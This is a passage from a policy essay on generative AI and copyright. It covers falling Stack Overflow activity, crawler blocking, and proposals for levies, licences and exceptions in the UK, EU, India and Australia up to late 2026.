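*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares weekly posting on Stack Overflow with activity on four sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute: two mathematics forums and the Russian and Chinese equivalents of Stack Overflow. Posting on Stack Overflow fell 15.6% relative to those sites. The same researchers later estimated a 25% fall within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), with the largest drops in the most widely used programming languages. That pattern supports the explanation that ChatGPT was replacing Stack Overflow,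 since a model's training data contains the most examples of those languages. The main weakness is the choice of comparison sites, because other changes during the same period may have affected them and Stack Overflow differently.

Simpler counts also show a decline. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) records between 240,000 and 280,000 new questions a month from September 2021 to January 2023, and fewer than 180,000 a month from April 2023. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports a 22% fall in answers. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't separate ChatGPT's effect from any decline already under way.

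By April 2026 researchers were asking whether Stack Overflow would survive as a source of data on what ordinary programmers do. The questions still posted there are harder, longer and better documented, which suggests that people now take routine problems to chatbots and post only the rest. If beginners have left, the people still posting are increasingly expert.

Some economists would not call this a loss. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, presents a theoretical model in which people contribute to a shared resource partly for the common good, and AI trained on their work supplies similar contributions. In the model, people then have more reason to make contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. The harder questions on Stack Overflow fit this prediction. But most people who ask a question want an answer, and the public archive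 was a by-product. An expert forum also needs newcomers, because today's beginner may be answering questions in ten years.

Copyright does little to address cases where people ask a chatbot instead of posting publicly. A programmer who does this has not withheld a work from anybody, since she never posted her question, and a right to opt out of training would not make it public.

### What the British government could not estimate

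Parliament required the UK government to assess the economic effect of its four options for copyright and AI. In the assessment, published on 18 March 2026, the government did not put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and acknowledged "substantial uncertainty". It said that a broad exception without an opt-out could reduce the incentive to invest in creative work, and that the overall effect of an exception with an opt-out on the growth of the creative industries was uncertain.

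The usual statistics do not help much in judging whether people share less. Britain's creative industries grew 60.3% between 2010 and 2024, compared with 24.3% for the whole economy. Most of that growth came before generative AI, and 42% of the sector's output comes from software and computer services, which include AI companies. A boom in AI could therefore make the creative industries look healthy while illustrators lost work.

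The case for loosening the law is not much better documented. The UK's share of notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 0% in 2025, but the government concedes that computing power and energy costs may explain the decline. Only about 1% of businesses said copyright risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The market for training datasets was worth about 1% of global investment in AI in 2024, but this is only weak evidence that developers as a whole can afford licensing, because they took much of their data without paying.

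The government has commissioned research on how creative firms license work for AI. Repeating the Unsplash comparison with writers or musicians, and asking those who post less why they do, would also help. For now there is good evidence that some people share less once they know machines have trained on their work, but no good evidence that people as a whole are publishing less because of it.

### Who pays when the web closes

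Restrictions on crawlers heavily affect people whom site owners never meant to exclude. Scholars and AI developers use Common Crawl's archive, so a site that blocks its crawler shuts out both. In April 2024, sites that did so held 13.3% of the text from the largest sources in C4, one of the three collections that Longpre and colleagues audited. Sites holding the same share blocked Anthropic's crawler, and sites holding 9.8% blocked Google's AI crawler. Sites holding 3.2% blocked the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages. *terms.txt* (2026) describes such blocks as a side effect of publishers' reaction to commercial training crawlers.

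Researchers who study the web through lists built from crawls undercount the sites that opt out. In a random sample of Slovak domains, Lawenda found that 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on a list built from Common Crawl. The list missed about a third of the opt-outs because sites that refuse the crawler rarely appear on it.

Developers who respect objections lose training data. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, was trained without the pages of any website that had blocked even one of a list of AI crawlers, including pages collected before the block. A company that ignored the objections, or relied on its old copies, kept those pages. The loss may still be tolerable. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) concludes that developers can train strong models on data that complies with robots.txt, but its experiments were at a university's scale, and it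 leaves open whether the same holds for much larger models or for a web with many more opt-outs.

Large companies can still get content as the web becomes more closed. They can buy licences, and the UK government notes that most reported deals are between large rightholders and large developers. Firms that own or have agreements with social networks can train on what users post there. Google has about twice as much access to web content as other leading AI companies, according to Weiss and colleagues, because it uses the same crawler for search and AI and few sites can risk leaving its search results. Public-interest researchers, archivists and independent developers, whom the Mozilla Foundation counts among those who lose access, have no search engine that would give sites a similar reason to let them in.

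People who never chose to restrict their content may also lose out. Longpre and colleagues expect text from crawlers that obey robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media towards company sites and online shops, so models trained on it would learn less from journalism. In smaller languages, a few hosting companies can also change what text is available for training. When Shoptet changed a default setting, it withdrew the text of thousands of Czech and Slovak shops from AI training, and most of the owners probably never made that decision themselves.

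## What could replace or repair the distinction?

A hosting company's default setting is a poor way to decide who may train on a shop's text, and lawyers have proposed several changes to the law. Lawmakers could allow training without permission or payment and judge only what models produce, allow training but make companies pay, require a licence, or keep an exception for some purposes only. Under each rule, somebody must still distinguish a machine's use of a work from a person's, but at a different point, and some rules make this much easier than others.

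### Judge only what comes out

If copyright looked only at outputs, a company could copy any work to train a model and would be liable only for texts, pictures and songs that reproduce someone else's expression. Lemley and Casey's fair learning argument supports most of this approach, and Singapore's exception comes close to it, apart from its conditions on access. An author would have the same claim against a novel written by a machine as against one written by a human rival, and no judge would have to decide whether the model had read, mined or learned from her novel.

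A judge in Delhi gave this position some support in July 2026. ANI, an Indian news agency, had sued OpenAI for training on its articles and asked for an order against the company while the case continued. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal refused. He held provisionally that the training was fair dealing, a set of exceptions in Indian copyright law, and thought it "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training needed licences from many sources. He also considered the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them without paying. The finding concerns only ANI's case, and the cost argument shows only that a developer can't sign thousands of contracts, a problem that one licence from a single body would also solve.

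The rule would still need the old distinction in one case, because someone who downloads a million films without paying would have to show that a program analysed them and that staff did not watch them. Lawmakers would also have to say whether publishing a model's weights counts as producing an output, since the Munich court found song lyrics in such weights.

The main problem is that a composer who loses clients to a song generator still has no claim, because copyright doesn't protect style. Extending copyright to style would help her, but it would also restrict human composers who learned from one another. Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, accepts that copyright does not apply where a generator copies no content, and proposes a levy for authors that is separate from the usual infringement claims. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*,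 both the providers and the operators of AI services would pay it. Drexl thinks companies should be able to accept the levy, because good models depend on human work.

### Allow training and make companies pay

The best-known plan of this type comes from Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, he opposes individual licences for training because the fees and negotiation costs could leave European AI companies unable to compete. He would instead base payment on the "literary and artistic output" of generative systems. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, he proposes that collecting societies, which gather royalties on behalf of many authors, receive the money and spend it through social and cultural funds for human creators.

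In *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes* (2025), Christophe Geiger, a law professor in Rome, proposes giving authors a right to be paid for the training itself, an idea he developed with Vincenzo Iaia.

A payment for training requires someone to decide which training counts. Training a chatbot plainly does, but a spam filter also learns from other people's emails. An output levy avoids that question but requires the law to treat what machines make differently from what people make. A composer who writes a jingle at the piano owes nothing, while the provider of a song generator pays. The levy is fairly easy to administer if it falls on the companies that sell the service, but it would be unworkable if an official had to inspect each illustration to see whether a machine had drawn the background.

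India's proposal is the most detailed from any government. A committee formed in April 2025 by the DPIIT, the ministry department responsible for copyright, published it that December as *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. The committee rejected both the free mining exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted (IP Helpdesk, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025). Developers would get a blanket licence to train on every work they can lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. A central body would collect the royalties. These would depend on revenue, and companies would also owe them for past training (BananaIP, *Use of copyright works for AI in India*). The plan reversed the ministry's position of February 2024, that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside fair dealing (*One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*).

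Any such scheme may not have much money to divide. If AI companies earn $1 billion a year in a country that sets the rate at 2%, the scheme would raise $20 million. Shared equally among 40 million works, that comes to 50 cents each. A fund that gave it to 10,000 struggling writers and musicians could pay them $2,000 each, but most of the people whose work trained the models would get nothing. Senftleben's funds would therefore do more good than a royalty for each work, though they would look like an arts subsidy.

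Rightholders object most strongly to losing the power to refuse, because without it they can't negotiate a price. In a letter to Australia's prime minister on 2 November 2026, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of rightholder organisations, argues that a fund would reduce an exclusive right to "a mere entitlement".

The EU's Court of Justice has given that objection legal weight. Under Italy's implementation of the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive, AGCOM, the Italian communications authority, sets "fair compensation" if a publisher and an online service can't agree. The service must hand over the data needed to calculate it, and may not make the publisher less visible in search results during the talks. Meta challenged the scheme, and the Court's Grand Chamber ruled on 12 May 2026 in case C-797/23. Rosati (2026) explains in *Italian transposition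 of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law* that the judges accepted the scheme on two conditions. Publishers must remain able to prohibit uses of their work as well as charge for them, and a service that doesn't use press publications must owe nothing.

Rosati concludes that proposals to allow AI training without consent in return for payment are "devoid of legal foundation". That goes further than the ruling, which concerned what a member state may do when it implements a right the EU has already defined. EU lawmakers could change the right, much as they did for private copying, which the InfoSoc Directive lets countries permit only if rightholders receive fair compensation. A levy on outputs may also avoid the problem, because it would add a payment to training that Article 4 already allows and leave the opt-out in place. But the ruling makes it much harder for one EU country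 to introduce a scheme like India's by itself.

### Require a licence

A rule requiring a licence to copy would apply to people and machines alike, but in practice it would affect almost only machines, because people can read without copying. It would cover a program that scans the news for disease outbreaks as well as a song generator, unless the law kept an exception for research.

Some companies already buy licences. IT Brief Australia lists several deals, including Google's with the news agency AAP, OpenAI's with The Guardian and News Corp, and Canva's with Getty Images. The three largest record companies have also signed agreements with AI platforms.

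These are deals between large organisations over valuable collections. But Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, considered licensing the open web commercially unfeasible, according to the law firm Ashurst. It would mean dealing with hundreds of millions of websites, many with owners nobody can identify. If each of 200 million sites cost a developer $5 in administration, the developer would spend $1 billion before paying any authors.

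Collective licences reduce that cost. Under an extended collective licence, a society that represents many authors can also license the work of people who never joined. They can usually opt out, which brings back the problem of signalling the choice to a machine. Even a well-organised licensing market may not help authors much. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* points out that relying on licences alone assumes publishers and record companies will share the money with individual authors.

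A website can also charge for access, regardless of copyright law. Its server recognises an AI company's crawler and withholds the page until the company pays. Of all these proposals, this one depends most directly on telling a machine from a person, since the same server has to let readers in for free. It works for crawlers that identify themselves, but a newspaper would have the same trouble recognising an agent in a reader's browser as Amazon had with Perplexity's.

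### Can publishers bargain?

Licensing and paid crawling both assume that owners can refuse. Szpunar made the same assumption when he said publishers had a strong bargaining position. Schrepel objects that Szpunar never asked what each side could do without a deal (its "outside option" in economics).

Suppose a local newspaper earns $1,000 a month from its site and loses $300 of that to chatbot answers, while visitors from Google bring in $400. If blocking Google's bots would cost the newspaper all those visitors, it would save at most $300 and lose $400. It does better to let Google in for free, so Google has no reason to offer a fee. Google's newer opt-out controls should reduce the risk of losing those visitors, but the newspaper still has little to sell if Google can get the same news from the paper in the next town.

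Schrepel also criticizes Szpunar for what he left out. Since 2020 the French, German, Spanish and British competition authorities and the European Commission have all examined dealings between Google and press publishers, and by Schrepel's account none found that publishers can bargain on equal terms. Szpunar's opinion cites none of these inquiries and doesn't mention an investigation into the same conduct that the Commission had opened eleven months earlier. This undermines his assurance that the right Article 15 gives publishers will be worth a lot, but it doesn't show that he misread the article, which gives them the right whatever it turns out to be worth.

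Italy's scheme is one answer, since it sets a price when talks fail and protects a publisher's place in search results during negotiations. Szpunar accepted that a tariff may be better than individual licences where negotiating is expensive. A former chair of Australia's competition regulator has proposed a similar approach, in which licences are negotiated with the courts as a fallback (Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026)).

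### Keep the exception for some purposes

Lawmakers could repair the distinction by narrowing it. Copying would still be allowed without permission for research, or for analysis that does not generate anything, but other uses would need permission. Article 3 in the EU and section 29A in the UK already do roughly this for research.

Translation shows how hard it is to separate analysis from generation. A program that compares millions of English sentences with their German versions is doing statistical analysis of language, but it also produces German sentences that people read instead of a translator's. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German authors' alliance, told the European Commission in June 2026 that correcting machine output was replacing translation as a profession (Initiative Urheberrecht (2026)). A general language model, which does both analysis and generation, is even harder to classify.

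Sag's term "non-expressive use" is also open to dispute. In Australia, some technology companies and business groups have applied it to generative training itself. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music there, replied that these groups were still asking to use creative works without paying (IT Brief Australia).

Lawmakers could judge a system by its output rather than by a label, and deny the exception to any system that generates the sort of work it copied. That would suit specialised systems, such as a model that searches journal articles for new medicines. But a laboratory could not build one from a general model, because a general model can write articles. Somebody would also have to keep checking that a research model did not end up in a product, because a purpose stated when the copying happens is hard to enforce afterwards.

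### Where lawmakers stand in December 2026

Australia has come closest to choosing an approach. In October 2025 the Attorney-General's Department announced that the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception and would examine a paid collective licence. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company should train on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026)).

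On 15 September the independent senator David Pocock tabled leaked consultation papers titled *AI on Australian Terms*. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two models. In one, a company that had signed deals with enough rightholders could train on any Australian material whose owner had not protected it. In the other, the company would sign with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work.

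In October, rightholder groups from several continents wrote to Albanese that the Australian proposal was a text and data mining (TDM) exception "in all but name", in a letter published by the News Media Alliance (2026). They had a point about consent, since rightholders who said nothing would be treated as having agreed. But unlike the proposal, Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive doesn't require developers to make deals. Australia's former competition chief warned of a constitutional challenge, presumably because the constitution requires just terms when the federal government acquires property.

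In a report on 24 November, a parliamentary committee asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply, but it did not explain how payment would work. The government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027. Four days before the report, a law firm began investigating a class action against OpenAI, Google and other developers. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, notes that the two approaches conflict, because a payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead, while the plaintiffs would argue that it needed consent.

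India's plan has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared one by October (Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026)). The Delhi ruling also works against the plan, since a company already entitled to train for free has no reason to pay a royalty.

A report the European Parliament released in December 2025 endorsed compulsory licensing as "welfare-superior" (PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025)). But in a non-binding resolution in March 2026, members asked for fair pay and transparency and rejected a flat-rate licence for all training. The 2019 directive requires the Commission to review it, starting no earlier than June 2026, and rightholders have been submitting evidence. Germany's governing parties agreed that authors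 must be fairly paid for works needed to develop generative AI. The industry association Bitkom (2026) interprets this as requiring no new levy, because voluntary licences already let creators earn money. The UK has dropped its preferred opt-out exception and has not chosen a replacement.

### When training can move

Any of these countries can change its law, but a developer can copy somewhere else. The Productivity Commission found that most training happens outside Australia and that Australian law makes training there less attractive, as the law firm Simpsons reports. Suppose Australia adopted each proposal in turn, and a company trained a song generator in Singapore and sold subscriptions in Australia:

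| Australian rule | Does it reach the training in Singapore? | What an Australian composer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only outputs | It doesn't need to | A claim if a song copies hers |
| Payment for training | Only if the company owes it for selling in Australia | Perhaps a payment, and the same claim |
| Levy on AI services | It doesn't need to | A share of the levy, and the same claim |
| Licence for training | Only if the law also covers imported models | Perhaps a fee, and the same claim |
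| Exception for some purposes | Only if the law also covers imported models | The same claim |

The best argument for Senftleben's levy is that a company pays where its customers are, so it saves nothing by moving its servers, and a European developer is no worse off than an American one. The Australian committee's recommendation lacks this advantage because it concerns companies that train large language models in Australia. Developers could avoid the payment by training elsewhere, as most already do.

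A licensing requirement can apply to a model trained abroad only if the law treats the model as an infringing copy when it enters the country. Getty is asking the Court of Appeal in London for that result. The European Parliament wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Either change would make foreign exceptions much less useful. A newspaper's server can block a crawler just as easily whatever country it comes from, so charging for crawling remains almost as effective when training moves abroad.

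Much like section 29A in the UK, a purpose limit in Australia would restrict start-ups that can't afford to train abroad but would hardly affect OpenAI.

Governments know that companies can leave, and companies use that threat in negotiations. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI firms including Anthropic were offering Australia billions in data centre investment in return for a copyright exception. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary reportedly said in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training there until the copyright barriers are settled. Dean Ormston, head of APRA AMCOS, called this an attempt to remove the duty to pay "one country at a time". But data centres can run models as well as train them. Information Age reports that Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal anyway, and expects the company to use the site to answer Claude's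 users unless the law changes. Australia may therefore get much of the investment without the exception.

The Digital Creators Coalition, a rightholder group, warns that if Australia weakened its law, Australian companies would be unable to sell their locally trained models in the EU or the United States. Neither market has a general rule barring such models, and companies already sell models in both that they trained under other countries' exceptions. The warning would become serious if the Court of Appeal sided with Getty and other countries followed.
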